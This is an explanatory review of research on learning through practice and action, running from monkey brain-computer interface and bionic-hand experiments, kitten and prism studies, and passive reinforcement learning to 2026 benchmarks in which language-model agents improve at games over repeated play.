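With this rule the monkeys needed about a second to reach a target. After a few hundred trials the researchers changed the rule without warning. On some days they shuffled the ten patterns, replacing K B u with K P B u, where P is the shuffle. The monkey could still succeed with its usual patterns, but each one now pushed the cursor in a new direction. On other days they shuffled the individual channels, using K B Q u, where Q is the shuffle. The monkey then had to make its neurons fire in combinations they did not normally produce.

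One monkey then had 600 trials to recover, and the other had 400. The monkeys generally regained good control in the 42 analysed sessions with shuffled patterns, but mostly did not in the 54 with shuffled channels. When the original rule returned after a session with shuffled patterns, the monkeys were briefly worse at it, which is a sign that they had learned something else in the meantime. They showed no such dip after shuffled channels. The researchers scored each session by its best run of 50 trials, which overstates how well the monkeys typically did, but they used this method for both kinds of change.

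Sadtler and colleagues made sure that the changes were equally disruptive at first, so scores from the first trials did not predict which kind of rule a monkey would master by the end of the session. They also checked that both kinds of change moved the rule equally far from the original and required similar adjustments from individual neurons. For one monkey, they made the number of possible shuffles the same, at 3,628,800. None of these factors could explain the difference in learning. The remaining factor was whether the monkey's existing patterns of activity were enough for the new rule.

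The same pattern has since appeared in people. The University of Pittsburgh's *A Pitt discovery about learning comes full circle* describes an experiment in which participants used their brain activity to move a figure through a virtual environment. They adapted quickly to new mappings within their intrinsic manifold but made little progress with mappings outside it.

### A week instead of a session

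Sadtler and colleagues had tested learning only over hours, and they suspected that several days of exposure might help with the harder kind of mapping. Emily Oby and colleagues, from the same research groups, tested this in 2019 by again giving monkeys a mapping that required activity the animals did not produce at the start. Carnegie Mellon University's *Brain changes when mastering new skills* reports that after a week, with some coaching, a monkey could control the cursor. New patterns of activity had appeared and made this control possible.

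A one-session test would therefore have wrongly suggested that the monkey couldn't learn something that a week of training could teach it. But during that week the monkey practised with help from people who knew what it needed to learn, and it is unclear how far it would have got without them.

Later work by the same group suggests a firmer limit. The researchers challenged animals to produce a natural sequence of brain activity in reverse order. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the animals could not do it, even though a screen showed them what was required and they would be rewarded for succeeding. The researchers attribute this to how the neurons are connected. Establishing whether the limit is permanent would require longer training.

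Practice can also bring large gains when the interface suits the brain well from the start. A paralysed man known as T18 types with an implant that recognises 30 attempted finger movements. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* (2026) reports that practice raised his speed from between 30 and 40 characters a minute to 110. Better decoding is unlikely to explain this roughly threefold rise. The researchers kept the design of the decoding software fixed, and although they recalibrated it daily and had more training data in later sessions, it was no more accurate at recognising his intended movements at the end than at the beginning.

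### Natural and arbitrary control of a bionic hand

Engineers often try to reduce the need for practice by making a device respond to movements the user would make anyway. Schone, Udeozor and colleagues (2024) tested the benefits and drawbacks of this approach in *Biomimetic versus arbitrary motor control strategies for bionic hand skill learning*. They fitted a robotic hand to the left forearm of non-disabled participants and bound the participants' own hand. Eight sensors on the skin picked up muscle activity, which software used to identify the gesture the person was making with the bound hand.

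Twenty people used natural control, in which closing their own hand closed the robotic one. Another twenty used arbitrary control, in which unrelated gestures, such as holding up one finger or two, opened and closed it. Both groups trained for two to three hours a day over four days. They then switched to a third set of gestures, in which a thumbs-up opened the robotic hand and touching the thumb to the little finger closed it. A further twenty people tried this third set without any training.

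| Test | First day | Fourth day | After the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of simple grasping | Natural group faster | Natural group still faster, by less | Arbitrary group kept its speed; natural group fell to beginners' level |
| Moving fragile "eggs" without breaking them | No difference; 75% of people could not move one | No difference; both groups better | Arbitrary group better than both the others |
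| Stacking blocks while doing arithmetic | Arithmetic disrupted the arbitrary group more | No difference | Not tested |

Natural control looked like the better design on the first day, but by the fourth it had only a small advantage on the easiest task. After the switch, the performance of people who had used it fell back to its starting level. The arbitrary group moved an average of 4.4 eggs on the last day of training and 4.6 with gestures they had just learned. Schone and colleagues had predicted the arbitrary group's advantage after the switch before running the experiment, which makes a chance finding less likely.

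They think the arbitrary group learned something more general because it had to work harder, though they call part of this explanation speculative. The third set of gestures was itself fairly arbitrary, so that group may simply have benefited from spending four days learning to connect odd gestures with the robotic hand. Testing switches from arbitrary to natural gestures, and from natural to arbitrary ones, would help to separate the two explanations. Either way, a user's score with one mapping was a poor guide to how they would do with the next.

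The first-day gap also had more than one cause. The arbitrary group's first two gestures produced muscle signals that were more alike than those from opening and closing the hand, so that group had to be more precise to get the same result. The gap in speed remained after adjusting for this, but adjusting for how much the arithmetic disrupted people reduced it until it was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that much of the delay came from having to remember which gesture did what.

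### Does a tool become part of the body?

Many of these researchers describe skilled use as embodiment, meaning that the brain comes to treat the device as part of the body. Iriki's group took this view of the rake. *Triadic (ecological, neural, cognitive) niche construction*, a later review from that group, describes the monkey's image of its hand as stretching to include the tool. Cardinali's results fit this idea, since people moved as if their arms had grown longer.

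Tamar Makin, a neuroscientist who worked on both the Third Thumb and the bionic-hand experiments, is a prominent sceptic of the idea that the brain absorbs devices into its representation of the body. If it did, the people who use devices most should represent them most like hands. But Schone and colleagues cite brain-imaging studies in which experienced users of prosthetic hands and grasping tools represented their devices less like a hand than novices did. One of these studies, *Is an artificial limb embodied as a hand?* (Maimon-Mor and Makin, 2020), found that prosthesis users' brains represented different types of prosthesis as more similar to each other than to hands or tools, suggesting that prostheses had become a category of their own. *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023) also sets a demanding standard for claims that the brain has reorganised, requiring that a brain area take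 on a qualitatively new function, and applies it to the popular view that the brain incorporates tools.

*Alpha oscillations reflect similar mapping mechanisms for localizing touch* (2024) compared people's brain rhythms as they located touches on the hand and on a hand-held tool. The rhythms did not differ significantly in strength, and their distribution across the scalp was almost identical. The researchers conclude that the brain may reuse its machinery for sensing the body to sense through a tool. They say earlier evidence from the brain was scarce because most studies had measured the effects of tool use only afterwards. Similar scalp recordings do not prove that the underlying processing is identical, because the method is too coarse to separate neighbouring groups of neurons.

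Both sides may be right about what they measured. Maimon-Mor and Makin studied a brain area that processes how things look, and a prosthesis could look unlike a hand while the brain still used its ordinary sense of touch to feel through it. Other evidence is easier to explain without embodiment. In *Emerging of new bioartificial corticospinal motor synergies using a robotic additional thumb*, a few minutes of training with a different extra finger changed the signals from brain to muscles when people imagined grasping objects. The researchers suggest that the finger might rapidly enter the body schema, but the signals could also have changed just because people were planning a different grip, with six fingers instead of five.

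Kieliba and colleagues found that after people had used the Third Thumb for five days, brain activity for the different fingers of the natural hand had become less distinct, even though people were not wearing the Thumb in the scanner. They did not find this change in the group with the static Thumb, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Scans of 12 people a week or so later suggested that the change had at least partly reversed. The researchers could not tell whether the change helped people, harmed them or did neither.

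The dispute matters less for measuring practice than it might seem, because people can become skilled with a device whichever side is right. A feeling of ownership is also a poor substitute for a performance test. In the bionic-hand experiment, both groups reported about the same increase in feeling that the hand belonged to them and that they controlled it, but only one group kept its skill when the mapping changed.

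### How close is the new mapping to an old one?

The best predictor of how quickly people and monkeys learn these interfaces is whether they can already produce the commands needed, not how strange the interface seems. People have pressed down with their feet all their lives, so although moving a thumb with one's toes sounds very odd, they only have to learn that pressing harder moves the Third Thumb further. In Sadtler's experiment, the screen, targets and juice were the same whether the channels or the patterns were shuffled, so the two looked no different to the monkey, but the shuffled channels required commands that it could not already produce.

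Calling a mapping "close" after seeing people learn it quickly risks circular reasoning, and the account of the Third Thumb above has this weakness. Sadtler's experiment avoids it because the researchers worked out each monkey's usual patterns at the start of the day and chose the new mapping before they knew whether the monkey would learn it. The experiment is therefore the strongest evidence for the principle, although it comes from only two animals.

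How close an interface is to what someone already does predicts how soon they can begin to use it better than it predicts how good they will eventually become. Natural control of the bionic hand was closer to what people already did, yet three-quarters of the trainees could not move a single egg on the first day, and the groups did not differ. T18 could operate his keyboard from the start and went on to triple his speed. Even with a convenient mapping, fine control, speed and the ability to do something else at the same time took longer to develop than basic use.

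A short trial with feedback can therefore reveal an ability that depends on using existing commands in new ways. It is much more likely to miss one that depends on forming new commands, and early scores may not show which kind of problem the learner faces. Sadtler's experiment distinguished the two by measuring what the monkey's brain could already do before the new mapping was introduced.

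## Experiments that separate acting from watching

Users of the vibrating chair improved greatly once they could turn the camera, but turning it also changed what they felt on their backs. They may have learned because they were acting, or because a moving camera gave them better information than a fixed one. A yoked control separates these explanations by having one subject act while a second receives the same stimulation without controlling it. If only the first learns, the stimulation alone was not enough.

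### Ten pairs of kittens

Richard Held and Alan Hein ran the most famous experiment of this kind in 1963, with ten pairs of kittens. They raised the kittens in the dark and put each pair in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked in a harness on one arm of the carousel. The other rode in a gondola on the opposite arm, and a linkage made the gondola copy the walker's movements, so both kittens saw nearly the same thing.

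Held and Hein then tested whether the kittens could use their eyes to guide their movements. They checked whether each kitten stretched out its paws when lowered towards a surface and whether it blinked at an approaching object. They also put it on a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a patterned surface just beneath one side and a long drop beneath the other. The walking kittens reached, blinked and stepped off on the shallow side. The passengers did not reach or blink normally, and they chose the deep side about as often as the shallow one. After some days of moving freely in the light, the passengers also passed the tests.

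In 1970, Hein and colleagues tested whether the passengers were simply timid by letting each kitten use one eye while it walked and the other while it rode. Each kitten later passed the tests with the eye it had used while walking and failed them with the other, which general timidity cannot explain.

Attention is harder to rule out, because a walking kitten has to look where it is going and a passive one can doze. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues gave some passive kittens toy racing cars to watch, and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads. Both groups learned to tell deep from shallow without walking, while kittens that had as much light but less reason to pay attention did not. The carousel experiment also used only ten pairs of kittens, and other researchers had trouble replicating its result. It shows that seeing the world is not always enough to learn depth, but it doesn't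 show that the passive kittens failed because they didn't walk.

### Prism glasses

Held's group also studied adults wearing prisms that shifted their view to one side. People who reach for an object through such a prism miss at first, then learn to correct, and miss in the opposite direction after they take the prism off. That opposite error is a measure of how much they have adapted.

In a 1958 experiment, people watched their own hand through a prism. Some moved the hand themselves, some had an experimenter move it, and some kept it still. Only those who moved it themselves adapted to the prism. Held and colleagues later found that people wearing prisms adapted if they walked around but not if somebody pushed them in a wheelchair. People who drove the wheelchair themselves did not adapt either, so controlling the movement was not enough. Held concluded that the brain has to link its commands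 for a particular behaviour, such as walking, to the new sights that follow.

Seven studies published between 1964 and 1979 found no significant difference between active and passive movement. One of them, *Motor-sensory feedback and geometry of visual space* (Gyr, Willey and Henry, 1979), partly repeated a 1963 experiment on how prisms change the perception of straight lines. It found no significant difference with either a prism orientation used in the original or one that should have worked better. Other researchers produced adaptation in people who did not move at all.

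Welch (1969), in *Adaptation to prism-displaced vision*, varied the information people received while everyone moved their own finger. The hundred students were split into five groups of 20, four of which wore a prism. Students who made 15 attempts to point at a real rod and correct their misses showed an average aftereffect of 4.8 centimetres, compared with 2.4 centimetres for those who saw their finger through the prism but had no target. In a second experiment, with 16 people and 30 attempts, the averages were 5.1 and 2.7 centimetres. Welch suggested that people adapt using any information available about the error, and adapt more when they have more of it. However, students with a target were also practising the correct movement, and the experiment could not separate the effect of that practice from the effect of the extra information.

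By the late 1970s most researchers in the field accepted that moving oneself helps people adapt but is not essential. The psychologist Irving Rock had argued in 1966 that movement matters only because it lets people pick up certain information. That is close to Briscoe's view of the camera on its tripod.

### A game-playing agent that only watches

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a machine version of the carousel. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts itself to earn more. Their agents were neural networks that learned to play Atari video games. For each situation s and action a, the network holds an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally takes a random one. After each move it can update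 the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ Q̄(s′, a*)

r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation, and a* is the action that currently looks best there. Q̄ is a slightly older copy of the network, and γ is a number just below one that makes later rewards count for less. The right-hand side includes one of the network's own estimates, so an error in one estimate can spread to others. Learning from such estimates is called bootstrapping.

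Ostrovski and colleagues trained two networks, an active agent and a passive agent, with the same design but different random starting weights. The active agent played for 200 million steps, and both agents learned from its games, using the same batches of data in the same order. The passive agent played only when the researchers tested it, and it did not learn from those tests.

Across 57 games, the passive agent generally failed to learn adequately from data that was enough for the active agent. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of situations on average. In about 12 of the games, the passive network greatly overestimated the value of some actions, and the error grew with training.

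In a second, stricter version of the experiment, the researchers froze an agent that already played well and trained an exact copy of it on the frozen agent's play. The copy quickly got worse at all but the easiest games. In another variant, a new network learned to predict the frozen agent's scores accurately but never played better than chance.

For example, suppose the true values of three actions are 10, 6 and 1. The active agent almost never takes the third action, so the passive agent has little data on it and estimates its value at 12. When the passive agent plays, it picks the third action and does badly. An active agent with the same wrong estimate would also pick that action, but it would learn from the reward of 1 and correct the estimate.

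The researchers then changed one feature at a time to find out what caused the gap:

- They gave the passive agent the active agent's estimates to learn from, in place of its own. The overestimation stopped, but the gap shrank only a little, so bootstrapping makes the problem worse without being its main cause.
- They made the active agent take more random actions, which put more alternatives into the data. The passive agent then came closer to its twin.
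- They let the passive agent learn partly from its own games. With 10–20% of its data from this source, the gap shrank substantially, and with 50% it disappeared.
- They gave the passive agent more updates on the same data, and it got worse. Too little training was therefore not the explanation.
- They shared every layer of the active agent's network except the last, so that the passive agent trained only the output layer. It then played as well as the active agent.

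The best-supported explanation is that the data has gaps and the network makes poor predictions about the missing cases. The evidence for the data's role is more direct than the evidence for the network's. Ostrovski and colleagues describe the layer-sharing result as only a hint that the network generalises too freely.

### What later experiments changed

Later work explains some of the mechanism. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) reports that a single update, on only 32 moves, changes an agent's preferred action in a significant proportion of situations. An agent that plays soon encounters the bad changes, but one that only watches cannot detect them. *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) found that passive networks also had lower-rank internal features, which roughly means they used fewer independent features to describe a situation. The lower rank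 could be a cause of the poor play or another symptom of the same problem.

Agents vary in how much of their own experience they need. In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024), a passive agent that generated 10% of the shared data still did significantly worse than its active partner. In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that about 10% was generally enough. Unlike the Atari agents, their agent, DreamerV3, learns to predict what will happen next and then practises inside its own predictions.

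Chen and colleagues covered 31 tasks, including simulated walking robots, robot arms and simple games. Passive agents again often did worse than active ones, and in a simple maze only the active agent reached the goal. The passive agents drifted into places that the recordings barely covered, where their predictions were poor, and the resulting mistakes took them further astray. They did even worse when trained only on the later, more skilled half of the active agent's recordings, because skilled play visits even fewer of the places where a learner might end up. When the researchers let passive agents collect data only after their predictions became unreliable, the agents collected an average of 5.7% and matched those that collected 10% on a fixed schedule.

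They also recorded an agent whose only aim was to explore. Passive agents trained on those recordings generally did better than the exploring agent, and on some tasks they matched an active agent trained for the task. They did much worse on hard tasks, such as making a four-legged robot run, because much of the exploration was irrelevant. Still, a learner can do well without acting if it has a record of another agent's relevant mistakes and their results.

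### Learning how to experiment from other people's experiments

Language models learn mostly from text written by others, so they might share the passive agent's weakness. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) describes the same difficulty in language agents that imitate recordings of experts. These agents never see what would have followed a different action, so a small departure from the expert's path leads to unfamiliar situations where errors build up.

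In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue that an agent can still learn how to experiment by watching. Their simplest test used five variables, A to E, some of which influenced others, and the links changed in every episode. In the training recordings, an expert first changed each variable in turn to see its effects, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. The agent learned only by imitating these recordings, in which D never affected E, even indirectly.

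The researchers then let the agent act in new systems where D was the main influence on E. It ran the experiments, found the link and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices were closer to the best strategy than to simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value. In a follow-up, observing the new system was not enough, and the agent needed to intervene in it.

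The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict the next word. In a text game, it could change one object's colour, shape or texture and then learn whether choosing that object earned a reward. An object earned the reward if it was the odd one out in one of these properties, but the model wasn't told which. The model first saw four example games in which only two of the three properties ever mattered, and then played games that depended on the third. It succeeded only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers had selected examples that worked well, and the model chose from a short list of options, so the result shows what it could do under favourable conditions. Chinchilla is far weaker than current models, so its successes are more informative than its failures.

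These results are compatible with the Atari ones because the passive Atari agent had to learn the facts of a game from someone else's play, whereas Lampinen's agents learned a method from other people's experiments and gathered the facts by acting. Lampinen and colleagues say they are not claiming that passive learning is as good as active learning, and their systems were small, with few possible experiments. An agent with frozen weights could have learned the method in training, but it would still have to get the facts about an unfamiliar interface from documentation or its own attempts.

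### Why acting can help

A simplified version of the text game has two possible rules. Either the object with the unique colour earns the reward, or the object with the unique shape does. In every recorded game, the player chose a pink triangle from a group of white squares and won.

| Choice | Result if colour matters | Result if shape matters |
|---|---|---|
| Pink triangle among white squares (every recorded game) | Reward | Reward |
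| Pink square among white squares (the learner's own test) | Reward | No reward |

Because colour and shape always go together in the recordings, the colour rule and the shape rule both predict every result. Even a thousand recordings would leave the two rules exactly as likely as they were at the start. A learner that can act can separate colour from shape and settle the question in one move, by painting a white square pink and choosing it. Tests in which agents must discover hidden rules depend on moves like this.

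A watcher could have learned the same thing from a recording of somebody choosing a pink square, but only once such a recording came along. A learner that acts can choose the test that settles its own uncertainty, which the recorded player may have had no reason to try. Someone could also tell the watcher the rule. Lampinen and colleagues trained passive agents on equally ambiguous recordings, along with explanations that mentioned only one feature, and the agents then chose by that feature.

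Recordings can mislead as well as leave gaps. Suppose an operator opens a valve only after hearing pressure build up, and the log contains valve movements and alarms but no sounds. Opening the valve will appear to cause alarms, even if it prevents some. A learner that opens the valve at random times can measure its real effect, because the timing no longer depends on what the operator hears.

Acting also produces examples of the learner's own mistakes, which the passive Atari agents lacked. An expert's recordings contain few bad positions, and so few recoveries from them. Examples of the learner's own mistakes are harder to replace with instructions, because nobody knows in advance which mistakes a particular learner will make.

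### Twin copies of a language model

Russell Church pointed out in 1964 that yoked experiments are biased when the paired animals differ from each other, as the kittens did. The active animal's behaviour sets the timing of events, so the timing suits that animal better than its partner, and testing more pairs does not remove the bias. Schulz (2026) avoided this problem in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* by using two identical copies of a small language model.

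Schulz trained both copies on a two-turn button game. One copy usually earned a reward for a particular pair of answers, while the other received the same rewards as the first, whatever it answered. Both then learned a new version of the game. In all eight pairs, the copy that had controlled its rewards learned faster. Its average gain was 4 percentage points larger, although both copies ended up at about the same level. Copies with no reward training learned about as fast as those that had no control over their rewards, so the difference arose mostly because having control helped, not because lacking it did harm.

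The two copies had also practised different answers, so a second experiment fixed the answers in advance. One copy was rewarded for a particular answer, and the other was rewarded at random. The consistently rewarded copy learned a different task faster in all 16 pairs. Since neither copy chose its answers, this advantage came from feedback that depended on the answers. The experiment did not test whether choosing answers helps.

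The first experiment also gives a small example of a misleading early score. On two of the four things the copies had to learn, the copy with control started slightly behind its twin, by 2.4 and 0.9 points, but was well ahead after four updates. On those two, a test before the new training would have ranked the slower learner first. The models were small and their weights changed as they learned, so the result is more relevant to how a model responds to further training by its developer than to what an agent with frozen weights gains from practice.

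## Tests of agents that repeat an unfamiliar task

In 2026 three groups tested whether agents with frozen weights get better at a game by playing it repeatedly. Two groups found large gains for at least some agents. The third, at the research organisation Epoch AI, found none at first but some later with newer models.

### Twenty games with hidden rules

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 text games for *Learn2Play Bench* whose rules players have to discover for themselves. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion but working hard does not. In another, the player chooses dishes for a king and must work out his tastes from what he accepts and rejects. Each game lists the possible actions, describes the result of each action the player takes and gives a score at the end. Agents played 15 of the games five times in a row and the five hardest ten times, with frozen weights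 and no access to the games' code. They played each series three times, starting afresh each time.

Scores are percentages of a reference score, which is the best possible result where the researchers could establish it and an estimate elsewhere. The main measure of improvement is

learning gain = average score in the last k episodes − average score in the first k episodes,

where an episode is one complete game, and k is 2 for the five-episode games and 3 for the ten-episode ones. A second measure, the learning slope, is the slope of the straight line that best fits all the scores. An agent that scored 20, 30, 50, 60 and 70 would have a learning gain of 65 − 25 = 40 points and a slope of 13 points per episode. Learning gain tends to understate the practice gain defined earlier, because the early average includes episodes in which the agent had already practised.

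For three models, Li and colleagues compared agents that forgot everything between episodes with agents whose prompts included complete records of the earlier ones.

| Model | Learning gain, nothing carried over | Learning gain, full records carried over |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +0.3 | +16.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −5.1 | +11.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini | −0.1 | +5.9 |

This is the clearest evidence of practice in the study, because the records are the only difference between the columns. An agent that remembers nothing can't get better or worse through experience, so the −5.1 for Opus 5 must come from chance or from some later games being harder. A gain of a few points may therefore not reflect learning.

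The researchers also ran eleven models in OpenCode, an open-source coding scaffold that keeps earlier episodes available. All eleven improved, with learning gains from +9.2 for GPT-5 Mini to +25.2 for Qwen 3.8 Max. OpenCode also lets a model run calculations and write files, which could explain part of the contrast with the forgetful agents. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, 61.0, although it improved less than Qwen, which averaged 51.1.

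### What the agent should keep

Many memory systems turn an agent's experience into short lessons instead of keeping the full record. Li and colleagues conclude that raw records can support better learning, but this depends on the model. Raw records beat four such systems on every measure with Kimi K3, but did not come first on any measure with Opus 5.

The logs include an example of a faulty summary. In a game about combining ingredients to make gems, one agent tried only one combination of higher-grade gems, jade with opal, which failed. Its memory system then added an instruction never to combine gems of those grades, ruling out combinations the agent had not tried. The agent scored 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83. An agent with the raw record could have seen that the rule was based on one failure.

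Another system, Agent Workflow Memory, saves procedures only from successful episodes. Its learning gains with the three models were +4.8, +0.7 and −2.9, each the smallest or nearly the smallest among the systems that saved anything. This is consistent with the passive Atari agents, which had trouble when they lacked examples of their own mistakes, although Agent Workflow Memory also differs from the other systems in ways unrelated to how it treats failure.

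The scaffold also changed how much agents learned. Opus 5 had a learning gain of +21.3 in OpenCode and +27.1 in Claude Code, its developer's scaffold. GPT-5.6 Sol had a gain of +14.5 in OpenCode and +22.2 in Codex, the scaffold made by its developer, OpenAI. Li and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that developers train models to work in their own scaffolds. GPT-5 Mini, the weakest model, averaged only 22.3 in OpenCode, compared with 30.5 in the simple loop where it remembered nothing. The gain from practice therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold, and an agent can improve with practice in one scaffold while still playing worse than it would in another.

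### When the game changes

Ten of the games change their characters, objects or layout between episodes but keep the same rules. To see how much the changes slowed learning, Li and colleagues had agents play these games ten times in the usual way and ten times with the same characters and layout throughout.

| Agent | Learning slope, game unchanged | Learning slope, game changes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode | 4.10 | 3.51 |
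| Claude Sonnet 5 in OpenCode | 4.90 | 2.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenCode | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 2.51 | 2.71 |
| Claude Opus 5 with nothing carried over | −0.49 | −0.41 |

Of the nine systems with memory in this comparison, Sonnet 5 improved fastest when the game stayed the same but second slowest when it changed. It had apparently learned a lot that applied to only one version. In a game about pleasing a boss, Opus 5 used a link it had found between the objects on a boss's desk and the boss's preferences, while Sonnet 5 tested each new boss from scratch. Still, all nine systems kept improving when the game changed, so memorised answers can't explain all of the learning.

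### How people did

Between 21 and 30 college students played each game. Li and colleagues report that the top human players reached a peak score of 84.3, higher than any agent's. The researchers picked the best player separately for each game, so this figure combines the best performances of up to 20 people. The average student's peak was 43.6, lower than every agent's except GPT-5 Mini's in OpenCode. Ten of the eleven models in OpenCode exceeded the average student's learning gain of +10.4. Unlike the students, agents in OpenCode could write code, which helped in a game about predicting a machine's outputs.

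The best students varied their approach more than the agents did. In the games that never change, consecutive attempts by the top three students had an average similarity of 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.66 for Opus 5 with the various memory systems. After a drop in score, the students set a new personal best on the next attempt 13 times out of 39, and the agents did so 52 times out of 238. The comparison favours the students because it sets the best of them against unselected agent runs, but agents also tended to repeat partly successful strategies in Epoch AI's experiments.

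### Agents that write their own tools

Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Plasticity*, gave agents more practice and let them save programs as well as notes. They describe one round of learning as

I(t+1) = U(I(t), E(t)).

I(t) is the set of programs, strategies and notes that the agent has saved after t rounds, and E(t) is the evidence from its latest training games. U is the revision, which the same model carries out. The weights stay frozen, and each game begins with an empty context window. Software checks that the revised files are well formed and that the programs run, but not that the changes improve the agent's play.

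In the main chess experiment, which the researchers call Hard, agents played 16 training games per round for 20 rounds against a reduced-strength version of Stockfish, a chess program. After each training game, a much stronger version of Stockfish graded each of the agent's moves. At each stage the agent also played 12 held-out games against opponents of similar strength and 12 against a stronger one. The model never saw those games or their results when it revised its files. A score is 100 × (wins + half the draws) ÷ games.

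| Model | Held-out score before practice | Average held-out score over the last five stages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 37.5 | 73.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0 | 66.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | near 0 | 36.9 |

Each starting score comes from only 12 games and could easily be off by ten points, but the gains are much larger. An evaluator who tested GPT-5.6 Sol only at first contact would have wrongly concluded that it could not score 30 against these opponents. Several other models stayed close to their starting scores even after practice.

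Results also varied by game. On a small Go board, Fable 5's score rose from 20% to 80%. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 40% to 77.5% at Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. Claude Opus 4.8 improved substantially at Hex but got worse at Go.

Gains against stronger opponents were generally smaller or less consistent. Fable 5 went from 0% to 50% against the stronger Go program, a somewhat smaller rise than against its usual opponents. GPT-5.6 Sol was an exception at Hex, where it improved by 50 points against stronger opponents and 37.5 against similar ones. These results show transfer only within one game, and the researchers did not test whether an agent's chess files helped it at anything else.

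### A long game with little feedback

NetHack, a computer game about exploring a dungeon, takes far longer than a board game and hides most of the map. Six models played ten new games at each of 41 stages and revised their files between stages. Only Opus 5.5 showed a clear, lasting gain, with its average score rising from about 2,000 over the first three stages to about 5,800 over the last five. Opus 5 rose from about 1,500 to 1,900, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from about 570 to 420 despite having learned the board games well.

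Opus 5.5's progress was uneven. Its average jumped to 9,015 at the tenth round, mostly because of three very good games, and later averages ranged from about 3,500 to 16,700. Each model went through the process only once, so another run could turn out quite differently. One lesson that is easy to trace concerns prayer, which in NetHack can heal a character in serious trouble but can be fatal at the wrong time. Opus 5.5 had written a controller that blocked risky prayers, then bypassed it with direct keystrokes and died. It saved a rule to pray only through the controller, and in a later game the controller delayed prayer until it was safe and the character recovered. Even so, later agents sometimes broke the rule and died.

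### The price of a gain

Singh and colleagues define plasticity as the improvement in the held-out score for each unit of learning cost:

P = (S(T) − S(0)) / C(T),

where S(T) is the score after T rounds and C(T) is the cost so far of playing training games and revising files. With this formula, P keeps falling once an agent stops improving but continues to spend. To avoid that, the researchers fit a curve to the scores,

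Ŝ(C) = S₀ + A · Cʰ / (Cʰ + C₅₀ʰ),

and measure plasticity at the first stage where the curve has completed 90% of its rise. Here S₀ is the starting score, A is the total rise, C₅₀ is the cost of the first half of the rise and h sets the curve's shape.

For Opus 5.5 in NetHack, the researchers convert scores to a scale on which one point equals about 63 game points. The fitted curve rises by 68.95 points in total and passes 90% of that rise, or 62.1 points, at the eleventh round. By then it has risen by 66.25 points at a cost of $1,072.73, so plasticity is 66.25 ÷ 1,072.73 × 1,000, or about 62 points per $1,000. If the calculation had run until the cost doubled, even the full rise of 68.95 points would have given only 32 points per $1,000.

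For the board games combined, plasticity was 298 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 233 for Opus 5 and 57 for Fable 5. Fable 5 played best in the end, but GPT-5.6 Sol improved much more cheaply. These figures depend on what companies charge, so they are a poor guide to the computation involved. But they suggest that an evaluator could afford to let some agents practise before testing them, at least on short games with automatic opponents.

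### What the agents saved

The models improved at chess largely by writing programs. Before practice, GPT-5.6 Sol chose each move itself and lost pieces. In the first round it wrote a chess engine, a program that searches through possible moves. In a later held-out game, that engine chose every move and won. Fable 5 also wrote an engine, then fixed it after specific failures. For example, after it lost credit for a game that reached the move limit, it changed the engine to value draws more highly as the limit approached.

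Fixes like this one show learning from experience, but a capable programmer could write a basic chess engine without playing a game. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of the games from that of extra time spent writing and revising code. They propose a control in which agents get the same budget for revision but no feedback from games. Until somebody runs that control, the rise in chess score is an upper estimate of what the agents learned by playing.

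Saved files helped only if agents used them. GPT-5.6 Luna, another OpenAI model, ignored relevant files on about 98% of chess moves, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on about 87%. Fable 5, Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol ignored them on 2–6% of moves. These figures are approximate because Gemini 3.1 Pro judged file use from the game logs, including its own. Using the files did not guarantee a large improvement, since Opus 4.8 used its files constantly but improved only modestly at chess.

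Some files made play worse. Luna sometimes lost games because it ran out of its allowance of model calls, and in its final notes it recommended saving calls by playing the first legal move on the list. It followed that advice on every move of one held-out game, losing a knight on move three and allowing checkmate on move thirteen.

### A board game that resisted practice

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, in which agents repeatedly play the opening part of Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. One playthrough takes a person two to four hours. Agents had the rulebook, a card database, a map and a place to keep notes. They knew that only the last fifth of their playthroughs would count, so they could experiment in the others.

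GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no clear improvement over 30 playthroughs. They stayed far below an expert player, who had completed 20 of the 21 objectives. Much of the gap came from fatigue, a penalty that removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when none are left. The expert took about 0.6 fatigue per round, which allows around 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1, which allows fewer than eight, so they had much less time to complete objectives. Random play took 3.5 per round.

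The agents also experimented very little. Players build a deck before they start, and the best deck may be able to score twice as much as the worst. Even a coarse classification gives 32 types of deck, but the agents kept returning to a few. Opus 4.8 tried about a quarter or a fifth as many decks as two older models, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1.

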